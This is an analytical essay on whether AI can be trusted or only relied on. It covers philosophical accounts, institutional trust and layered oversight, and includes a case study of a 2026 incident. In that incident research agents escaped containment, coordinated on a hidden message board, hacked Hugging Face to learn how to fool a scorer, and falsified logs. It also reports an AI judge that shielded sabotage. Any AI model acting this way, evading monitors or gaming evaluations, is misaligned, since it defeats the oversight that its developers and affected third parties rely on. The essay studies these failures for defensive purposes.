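Daus thinks engineers could build a robot that expresses mutual vulnerability, and that people would probably trust it more, but that it wouldn't give them relational autonomy. To give people that autonomy, the robot would have to recognise how much a person had at stake in a joint project and give her more freedom accordingly, for instance by relaxing the early deadlines if she badly needs to meet the last one. In 2021 he considered this unrealistic. He thought companionship would be even harder, because the robot would have to tell whether someone valued the relationship for itself.

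Language models have since become much better at picking up such things from conversation, so this obstacle has shrunk. It is also odd for Daus to emphasise it, because a robot that judged perfectly how much its user had to lose would still have nothing to lose itself, and by his own account the mechanism needs both.

Daus leaves open the possibility that people can sometimes trust robots. He notes that some people feel freer with a robot because it won't judge them, and he would decide case by case whether the lack of mutual vulnerability makes an interaction worse. He proposes that everyone who receives a companion robot also get a social worker. The recipient and the social worker would both want the robot to succeed, and could come to trust each other while working out how to use it. A clinic that offered the patient a chatbot could likewise give her the name of a pharmacist who would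 be accountable for its advice.

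## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

A chatbot with nothing to lose may still give a patient the right answer about her tablets. Many philosophers conclude that she can rely on such a system but can't trust it, however good it is. Others reply that this view treats one kind of trust as the only kind. People who think a good track record is enough to warrant trust tend to doubt that there is anything left to argue about.

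### The rope and the hand

The philosopher Giubilini borrows an example from Holton in which a climber can reach the top of a rock by holding a rope or by taking a friend's hand. Even if the two are equally reliable, she would feel let down if the friend didn't bother to pull, but not if the rope failed. She can use physics to work out whether the rope will hold. Giubilini thinks she can't calculate whether her friend will be willing to make the effort, so taking his hand requires trust, whereas relying on AI is like relying on the rope.

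But people do predict others' willingness. If the friend had already let go of two other people, the climber would use the rope. The example is more persuasive about how she would feel afterwards than about what she can calculate beforehand.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the fullest argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted. He accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable if it fails. What he calls the rational account of trust requires only these conditions. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, also require goodwill, and normative accounts require a commitment for which the trusted party is responsible. Ryan argues that AI can't meet the affective requirement because it feels nothing for its users, or the normative one because nobody can hold it morally responsible. He rejects the rational account because he thinks it describes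 reliance rather than trust.

Ryan objects that the rational account counts too much as trust. It implies that women can trust a sexist employer if they can accurately predict that fear of legal penalties will make him behave, which Ryan finds absurd. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observed that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, yet one may trust that person and another may not. Former enemies who make peace have to trust each other despite a terrible record.

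This is a good reason to distinguish trust from prediction, but it doesn't make trusting a chatbot look attractive. A former enemy may respond to being trusted, but the patient's trust won't make the chatbot's answers about drugs more accurate. If trust means going beyond the evidence, she seems better off without it.

Ryan's other main example comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagined a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to rush his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take the wheel. He feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because its software left it unable to do anything else. Ryan agrees that disappointment is the only fitting response. The argument is weaker than it seems, because a determinist would say that a human chauffeur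 couldn't have done anything else either.

Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks, and described their emotional displays as pre-defined and programmed. This describes language models poorly, because they can respond to situations their developers never considered. But his two main premises, that AI has no feelings for its users and can't be morally responsible, don't depend on that description.

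### Motives, uptake and shared values

Masotti reaches a similar conclusion without choosing a theory of trust. He sorts theories of trustworthy AI into three families and argues that most current systems fail the conditions of each.

Motivational theories of trust require the trusted party to do the right thing for the right reasons. Masotti thinks current systems can't act for the right reasons, if they act for reasons at all.

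Bidirectional theories also require the trusted party to respond to the trust, for instance by treating someone's counting on it as a reason to act. Masotti gives the example of relying on a foreign politician to win an election because her victory would benefit your country. She doesn't know you, and your reliance gives her no reason to campaign harder. Masotti compares AI systems to calculators, which produce the same sum whether or not anyone needs it.

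The third family requires the trusted party's reliability to come from sharing the relevant values of the person who trusts it. Masotti's example of a system that fails this requirement is the companion app Replika, whose makers, he says, designed it to maximise subscriptions.

The comparison with calculators is the weakest part of this argument. A calculator can't register that somebody needs the answer, whereas a chatbot often changes its answer when a user says what she plans to do with it. It is debatable whether that amounts to uptake, but it is no longer obvious that chatbots do nothing like it. The Replika example also concerns a company's commercial aims, and a company that wants subscriptions might train one model to flatter and another to be accurate. Masotti allows for exceptions and expects any trustworthy system to be one.

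### Whether reliability would be enough

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) that there would be no need for a morally trustworthy AI system even if engineers could build one. They discuss a tool that helps child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls alleging mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a risk score. If the score is above a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate.

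Suppose the tool gives a family 18 out of 20, and the screener needs to know whether to believe the score. Knowing the tool's confidence would help her. If its confidence matches its accuracy, an 18 given with 80% confidence deserves more weight than one given with 20%. An explanation would also help, such as that the score depends mostly on a parent's recent drug charge. Learning that a perfectly conscientious person had produced the score would not help her, because good people can be bad at predicting which children are in danger.

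Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is useful when there is no track record. If your partner is cutting your hair for the first time, you have no evidence of their skill, but you can expect them to be careful because they care how you would feel about a bad haircut. Their good character makes up for some of the missing evidence. Dorsch and Deroy think no such evidence is missing for a system that engineers have trained and tested on cases with known correct answers.

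They limit the argument to systems of that kind. A general chatbot isn't one, because people ask it about almost anything, including subjects nobody has tested it on.

Their argument also assumes that the system reports its confidence honestly. Testers can check this, unless the system behaves differently when it detects a test. A system that cared about not misleading people would be honest whether or not it detected one. So good motives, or something that worked like them, could matter most where the system's track record is a poor guide to how it will behave.

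### Trusting objects

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defends a kind of trust that people can have in objects such as a climbing rope. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of your mind. A climber who trusts her rope climbs without wondering whether it will hold. People trust online calendars and search engines in the same way, and they have to, because nobody has time to question everything.

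Nguyen also thinks that objects can betray us. When we stop questioning something, we make it part of how we think and act, as our own memory is. Someone whose memory fails at a crucial moment may feel betrayed by it without thinking it meant her harm. Nguyen also warns of a fault he calls agential gullibility, which is letting outside things into one's thinking too quickly. The patient would show this fault if she stopped questioning the chatbot after three good answers.

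Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among several, so he can accept that trust between friends involves goodwill. His account resembles that of Ferrario and colleagues, who treat trust as reliance without further checking. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, wonder whether the absence of checking is enough to separate trust from reliance. They think the argument soon becomes a clash of intuitions, because philosophers disagree both about what trust is and about which relationships are examples of it.

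In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an artefact's obligations can come from its function. A heart has no motives, but it ought to pump blood, and something has gone wrong if it doesn't. Similarly, a system built to detect tumours ought to detect them, and it is trustworthy in that respect if it is strongly disposed to do so. On this account, regular weather is reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no function.

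This account gives the word "ought" a meaning for machines without implying that they have consciences. But a system's function may serve someone other than its user. The holiday assistant that Manzini and colleagues imagined, which secretly favours airlines that pay its makers, may do exactly what its designers intended. Simion and Kelp could say that it is trustworthy at steering customers and untrustworthy at finding them good holidays. The customer would then have to know which function it has, and a general chatbot may have no single function. AlphaGalileo's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* describes a proposal to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, giving each system a profile on six criteria, including how far it can have an obligation to the user.

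### A separate kind of trust for AI

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), but he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". On his view, a chatbot is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Zanotti and colleagues answer that this is true only if trust in AI has to follow the pattern of trust between people. They propose two notions of trust. Both require the trusted party to be reliable, and both also require something ethical that gives the vulnerable party extra assurance. Between people, this may be goodwill or a moral obligation. With AI, it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy, none of which requires the system to have motives.

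They choose these features by asking what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is for. The EU guidelines list seven requirements, and accuracy falls under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. The others include privacy, human oversight and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues describe programs that detected skin cancer very well in tests, although some such programs were significantly worse on dark skin.

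That example doesn't quite show that reliability is insufficient. A program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a separate track record for them would reveal it. A better example would be a chatbot that answers every question about medicines correctly but passes the questions on to insurers. Measuring its accuracy would not reveal the breach of privacy.

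Zanotti and colleagues consider stretching the word "reliance" to cover such matters instead, but object that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. This objection is unconvincing, since a climber who merely relies on her rope is extremely vulnerable. Simion and Kelp argue that anyone who builds on a list also needs an account of what trustworthiness is, because without one it is hard to say why explainability should be on the list and something else shouldn't.

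Safdari's *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* (2024) begins instead with how people experience these systems. He argues that people first relate to a robot or AI system (an "otheroid", in his term) through empathy, as something like another mind, and that a basic form of trust can then grow from a history of interaction. He rejects the claims that trust in machines is nonsense, that it can't feel like trust, and that it is bound to do harm.

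Some users do have feelings that resemble betrayal. Masotti reports that users described great distress when Replika's owner removed some of the app's features. Safdari therefore has good reason to deny that people experience AI only as a tool. But a history of pleasant conversations can deepen empathy even if the system's answers are poor, so an account of how trust grows doesn't by itself explain when trust is warranted.

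### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a disagreement is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "trust", Ryan and Nguyen would have little left to argue about. Both could accept that a chatbot has no goodwill toward the patient, that she may be able to rely on it, and that she may reasonably stop thinking about whether it works. Nguyen calls this last attitude trust, but Ryan doesn't. Zanotti and colleagues mention that "trustworthy AI" could be treated as a metaphor, which would let critics keep using the phrase while denying that it is literally true.

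Disagreements about practice, such as whether to check the system's answers, are harder to resolve. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen defines it, the patient who trusts the chatbot doesn't check its answers. *Caveat Usor* accepts this definition but adds epistemic vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when signs of trouble appear. The patient wouldn't look for errors, but she would stop and ring the pharmacist if the chatbot contradicted the leaflet. Dorsch and Deroy would have her check how confident the system is in each answer.

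For paracetamol with ibuprofen, a common combination with a long record, all of this supports accepting the answer without further checking. When an answer is fluent but wrong and contradicts nothing she has read, vigilance won't help her, because she has noticed no sign of trouble. A low confidence score might, if the developer has made the scores accurate and the chatbot displays them. So she needs both vigilance and confidence scores, and neither depends on calling her attitude trust.

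Suppose the wrong answer puts her in hospital. Ryan and Giubilini would think it a mistake for her to feel betrayed by the chatbot, though she may have good reason to be angry with the company. Nguyen could see the feeling as understandable, like anger at a failing memory. It would do her no harm if it made her stop using a bad product, but it would if she took her anger out on the chatbot, accepted its apology and never complained to anybody who could pay for her treatment or fix the fault. Nguyen does not recommend that, and he could join Ryan in telling her to complain.

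The dispute matters more for how AI systems present themselves. Ryan objects to talk of trust in AI partly because it encourages people to treat machines as human. The EU guidelines use such talk throughout, but they also say that AI systems shouldn't represent themselves to users as human, and Zanotti and colleagues approve. If Safdari is right that trust starts with empathy, however, a company could gain more trust by giving its chatbot a name and a face and having it remember users' birthdays. Safdari doesn't recommend that companies exploit this mechanism, but a patient would be wise to discount any confidence it produces.

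The two sides also disagree about what a company may promise. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep the word "trustworthy" for people and organisations. Dorsch and Deroy propose that scientists and policymakers use "trustworthy" only when it means something more than "reliable". In an experiment they published in 2025, participants read guidelines for either trustworthy or reliable AI and then judged AI systems in cars. The label didn't significantly change participants' judgements of particular scenarios, but those who had read about trustworthy AI rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

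That supports Ryan's worry, since nobody had told the participants anything that would make a car benevolent. Zanotti and colleagues can fairly answer that the label "reliable" alone would leave out privacy and oversight, which patients also care about. A company could satisfy both, and tell patients more than "reliable" or "trustworthy" would, by giving specific facts about the chatbot. It could say, for instance, that the chatbot misses fewer than one in 200 dangerous combinations of prescription medicines, that nobody has tested it on herbal remedies, and that it keeps no record of the conversation.

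### Evidence that a system responds to reliance

One disagreement would remain even if everyone used the words "trust" and "reliance" in the same way. Suppose the patient's second medicine is so new that no test has covered it. If the chatbot is only a reliable tool, its record gives her no reason to use it here. She might still ask a pharmacist who had never heard of the medicine, because she could expect him to see that she was depending on him and look it up. Whether she can expect something similar of a chatbot is a factual question about how it behaves, and the answer bears directly on Masotti's second family of theories.

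Researchers could take a thousand dangerous combinations of medicines and ask the chatbot about each one in three ways. In the first version, the user is preparing a quiz. In the second, she will take both medicines tonight if the chatbot says yes. In the third, she has the same two medicines in front of her but will do whatever her pharmacist says, and is asking the chatbot only out of curiosity.

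If the chatbot missed 5% of the dangers in the quiz version and 2% in each of the other two, it would be taking more care when a real person is at risk, but not because she is relying on it. If it missed 2% in the second version and 5% in the other two, her reliance would explain the difference. If it missed 5% in all three, Masotti's comparison with a calculator would be fair.

A positive result could still come from a trained reaction to phrases such as "I'll take your advice". So the researchers would also have to test reliance that the user only implies, for instance by mentioning that she lives alone and that the pharmacy is shut until Monday. They could also add a competing pressure by having her say she badly hopes the answer is yes. A chatbot that treated her reliance as a reason to take more care would do so in both cases, whereas a merely sycophantic one would give her the answer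 she hoped for. If researchers could also find and suppress whatever inside the model registers her reliance, the extra care should disappear.

Philosophers would disagree about what a good result meant. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* offers a framework connecting theories of responsibility to cognitive processes, as a step towards identifying normative commitments in artificial systems. Ryan could reply that a system may respond to reliance in all these ways and still feel nothing, and the experiment wouldn't refute him. On a bidirectional theory that requires only the right response, though, the chatbot would have met the condition, and the patient would have a practical reason to tell it she was going to act on its answer.

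## Whether we trust the model, its maker or the institutions around them

A chatbot may be unable to make a commitment or pay damages, but the company that runs it can do both. When a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, she may be trusting that company, or the regulator that supervises it, and using the chatbot much as she uses the telephone. She already trusts the medicines themselves in this way, counting on a manufacturer, a licensing body and a pharmacy to have done their jobs, though she has never met the people who made them.

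### Friends and services

The security expert Bruce Schneier divides trust into two kinds in *AI and Trust*, a talk he gave at Harvard in September 2023. Interpersonal trust is trust in someone whose character we know, such as a friend. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, whatever their motives. If you ask a friend to take a package across town, you count on her, but if you post it, you count on the postal service and don't need an opinion of the postman.

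Schneier lists four things that make people behave well: morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technology. He thinks the first two support interpersonal trust and depend on human connection, including mutual vulnerability. Laws and technology support social trust, which can extend to millions of strangers. But rules that apply to everyone leave out much of each person's situation and can build in prejudice.

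The two kinds of trust are not sharply separate. One of Schneier's examples of social trust is Uber, where drivers and passengers rate each other, so reputation matters between strangers too. Baier would also classify much social trust as reliance, since Schneier says it amounts to reliability and predictability. Neither point undermines Schneier's main argument that people mistake services for friends.

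Companies encourage this mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier expects AI to make it worse, because people readily treat anything that speaks their language as a person, and a personal assistant will also know intimate details of their lives. He thinks they will assume that a system with a human manner is human-like underneath, and forget the company behind it. He calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for their users while secretly working for their owners. Replika's users were distressed when its owner removed features, which suggests he is right that people become attached to these systems. It doesn't show that they had forgotten the owner, and losing the features must have reminded them.

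Schneier proposes regulating the people and companies that control AI. He wants safety rules, laws that make them disclose how they train their systems, and penalties large enough to change their behaviour. He also suggests treating AI companies as fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, like the duty doctors have to patients and lawyers to clients. He also wants universities, charities or governments to build public models that people could run themselves and that would be accountable to voters as well as to the market.

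A fiduciary duty would require more than honesty. Suppose two hay fever tablets work equally well, and a chatbot's owner earns a commission on the more expensive one. The chatbot could truthfully tell a patient that the more expensive tablet is effective. An owner who had to put the patient's interests first would presumably also have to make the chatbot mention the cheaper one.

Schneier thought the EU and others were wrong to try to regulate AI systems instead of the humans behind them. This seems unfair to the current AI Act, which fines companies. He is more persuasive about power. If the patient's clinic replaced its telephone line with a chatbot, she would have to depend on it whether or not she trusted it. She couldn't punish bad service by leaving, so she would need somebody else to hold the clinic to a standard.

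### Chatbots as salespeople

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* advises people to think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson for the organisation that deploys it. Good salespeople listen, adapt what they say and make customers feel understood, and chatbots imitate all of this. OpenAI's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT strengthen the comparison.

The argument implies an awkward problem for regulators: making a chatbot more trustworthy may make people trust it less. Suppose two chatbots both get one in seven questions about herbal remedies wrong. If only one company publishes its error rate, patients may switch to the other company's chatbot and be no safer. Requiring both companies to publish would remove the disadvantage of being open about errors.

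The comparison reminds the patient to ask how the company makes its money. But the paper offers no measurements to support its claim that the aims of the organisations behind chatbots rarely match their users' well-being. Salespeople also differ, and on Hardin's account one who hopes to keep the patient's business has some reason to look after her.

The argument also assumes that a company can make its system pursue the aims the company has chosen. A salesperson may cheat customers on the company's orders, but better company motives wouldn't stop one who ignores orders.

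### AI as part of an institution

Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an AI system is already part of an institution. They see AI as a complex system spread across a larger organisation, and think other accounts of trustworthy AI face a dilemma. Some allow only full agents to be trustworthy, which means no AI system can be trustworthy, and the rest equate trustworthiness with reliability.

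To avoid both, they adapt an account of trust in institutions. An AI system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence of both. The child-protection tool in Allegheny County shows how this might work. Human screeners work with the tool under an agency's rules. The agency could change how screeners used the score if it learned that the tool was treating poverty as a sign of neglect. The tool, screeners and agency together would then respond to a moral fact that the software couldn't recognise.

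Purves and colleagues apply their account only to systems that help decide whether somebody qualifies for a benefit or a harm. An insurer's system for deciding whether to pay for the patient's second medicine would count, but a chatbot she consults herself wouldn't, because nobody is judging whether she qualifies for anything. The account therefore leaves out much of what people want to trust AI for. The demand for public evidence also seems misplaced as a condition for deserving trust. An agency that published nothing could still be competent and fair, and it would then deserve trust that outsiders had no good reason to give it.

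The computer scientist Jade Alglave reaches a similar view from engineering in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026). Alglave imagines a grandmother who renews her passport through an AI agent. The grandmother needs her application to reach only the passport office, and the agent mustn't quietly extend its own powers. She also needs a way to challenge a rejection, and a person to take over if the system fails. Engineers can provide some of this by building the right system around the model, but a right to correction requires legal backing, and accountability requires an organisation to take charge of the process.

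### How structural trust works

DeBardeleben makes the most detailed proposal for what should surround a model. Since fear of consequences can't restrain an AI agent, he wants organisations to arrange the work so that a bad decision is unlikely to do lasting harm. He calls this structural trust, and defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once somebody has assessed and limited the risk.

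His central rule is that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver or auditor. In his example of the failing physics simulation, one model drafts a change, and a second, which can see the diagnostic evidence, checks whether the change would hide a problem with the physics. Sensitive changes need further approval before a program carries them out, and that program can reach only a restricted part of the computer. Later, an auditor examines the whole series of changes, because changes that each look reasonable may together extend the agent's powers or weaken the checks on it.

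DeBardeleben also wants actions to be reversible wherever possible, with a record of who authorised them and a stop mechanism outside the agent's control. An agent's authority should match its task, and he thinks a modest model in a confined workspace may be safer than a better model with free access.

A clinic could apply the same rules to a chatbot that reorders prescriptions. The chatbot would propose an order, a separate program would check it against a database of drug interactions, and a pharmacist would approve anything new. The clinic could cancel a mistaken order until the patient swallowed the tablets. The checks would matter much more than the ability to undo, because nothing could reverse the mistake after that.

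With this arrangement, several things have to go wrong before the patient is harmed, and someone can find out afterwards what went wrong. She wouldn't need to believe that the chatbot cared about her. But DeBardeleben accepts that the arrangement only reduces risk and can't make up for a risk that people have badly underestimated.

It also works much less well if the reviewers share the proposer's faults. Suppose the chatbot proposes ten dangerous orders in a thousand, and the checking program catches 90% of errors. If the two make mistakes independently, one dangerous order gets through. Now suppose that six of the ten come from a false claim about a herbal remedy that both systems learned from the same websites. The checker misses all six and catches 90% of the other four, so about six get through. A second checker that had learned the same claim would hardly help.

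DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He recommends giving reviewers different information and tasks, and using models from different developers. His laboratory has a system in which several models work on a problem separately and then criticise each other's answers. Disagreement shows people that something needs attention, but models that agree may all have made the same mistake.

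### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows what evidence people would have checked under each view of trust, and what they might have missed. In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It had blocked many of the agents running on these models from reaching the internet or one another, but some found a way to leave each other notes on a shared internal system. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

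| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity disables the internal system, and staff repair it and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
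| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and had reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

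Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers and disqualify them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

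Before these reports appeared, DeBardeleben wrote that the system had kept to its assigned objective after its containment failed. That fits the agents that were trying to pass the test, but OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group.

Someone who relies on track records could say that OpenAI had evidence of a bad record and didn't use it. A record protects people only if somebody assembles it and shows it to whoever decides whether to continue. Staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the importance of the message board. When OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible, it found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe its systems had both become more common as training went on.

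OpenAI has since produced some better evidence. In a new test, it found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is encouraging, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold reduction from 50% leaves one case in 200, while the same reduction from 1% leaves one in 10,000. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

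It was clear throughout that OpenAI would have to answer for what its agents did, but that didn't ensure that someone stopped them. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can halt a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such a rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the test might have ended two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also locked the main model away, but only after its agents had done the damage.

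An outsider looking for costly signals could easily have been reassured before July. OpenAI had spent heavily on systems that monitor its models' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But it wasn't using them on these tests, so the spending was evidence of care in some parts of the company, but not in the part where the failure occurred.

OpenAI's behaviour afterwards is harder to interpret. Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of OpenAI's systems before OpenAI admitted its role, so the truth would probably have come out anyway. OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing the warnings it had missed in May and June, which outsiders might never have discovered. It also paused some training, which set back its own research.

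This evidence counts against the view that a system needs something to lose before trust in it is warranted. The closest thing the agents had to a stake was their score, and the penalty they expected for cheating led them to hide the cheating rather than stop. Some worked out how to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all were small trials. OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. Still, the agents' behavior is close to what DeBardeleben feared would happen if AI systems had a reason to protect themselves.

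OpenAI was exposed to the same danger as Hugging Face, because it was a Hugging Face customer and the agents also broke into OpenAI's own network. That gave OpenAI a good reason to prevent the attack, but this didn't help while it was unaware of the attack.

Some of the agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Its hesitation offered little protection because it accepted permission from an agent that had no authority to grant it.

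DeBardeleben's proposal fits OpenAI's failure best. The company relied on barriers that the agents could get around through one shared service, and it had no independent monitoring. It is now adding two separate layers of network isolation and requiring monitoring of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories still can't guarantee their agents will stay inside their tests, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

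The investigation itself ran into the problem of reviewers with shared faults. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, for much of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

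The case is poor evidence about whether ChatGPT gives the patient correct information on which medicines are safe together, because the models were doing a completely different task without ChatGPT's safeguards. It is much better evidence about how quickly OpenAI notices when its systems misbehave, which should matter to her if she is trusting the company to find and correct dangerous advice.

### Who watches the institutions

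A patient who distrusts a chatbot may not be reassured when a company vouches for it, since the company profits from her trust. If a regulator oversees the company, she can ask who oversees the regulator. Relying on institutions may seem only to move the problem of whom to trust.

The usual reply is that people can sue, inspect and vote on institutions. They can't sue a model or vote on it, and inspecting one reveals less than they would like. A company also has assets, records and staff who can testify, and it will usually still exist when a case comes to court, though it may have replaced the model several times by then. So moving the problem from the model to institutions can make it easier to solve.

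But not every remedy applies to every institution. The patient can vote for the government that appoints a regulator, but not for OpenAI's directors or METR's researchers. Her vote is one among millions, and she has to cast it on taxes and schools as well as AI. A lawsuit helps only if she knows she was harmed and can afford to bring it.

How much an inspection reveals depends on who sets its terms. OpenAI didn't pay Wijk and colleagues, though it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It let them see more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data. But it also set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation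 and its planned repairs, which the public would most need to know about before trusting the company again.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions the company had given the agents.

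These are reasons to make inspection compulsory. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A law could give investigators the access they need, so that they wouldn't have to stay on good terms with the company to get it.

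Institutions can oversee each other without an endless chain of watchers. None has to be above suspicion if several can expose each other and have different reasons for doing so. This applies DeBardeleben's rule about reviewers to organisations. For example, Hugging Face had no interest in protecting OpenAI, and it announced the break-in while OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

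It has the same weakness, because institutions can come to share an interest. A regulator may hope for a job at the company she inspects, and a government may want its country's AI companies to win more than it wants them to be careful. Schneier's public models would add a source of advice that doesn't depend on profit, but they could also be biased. A government chatbot might be excellent on medicines but unreliable on the government's record on hospitals.
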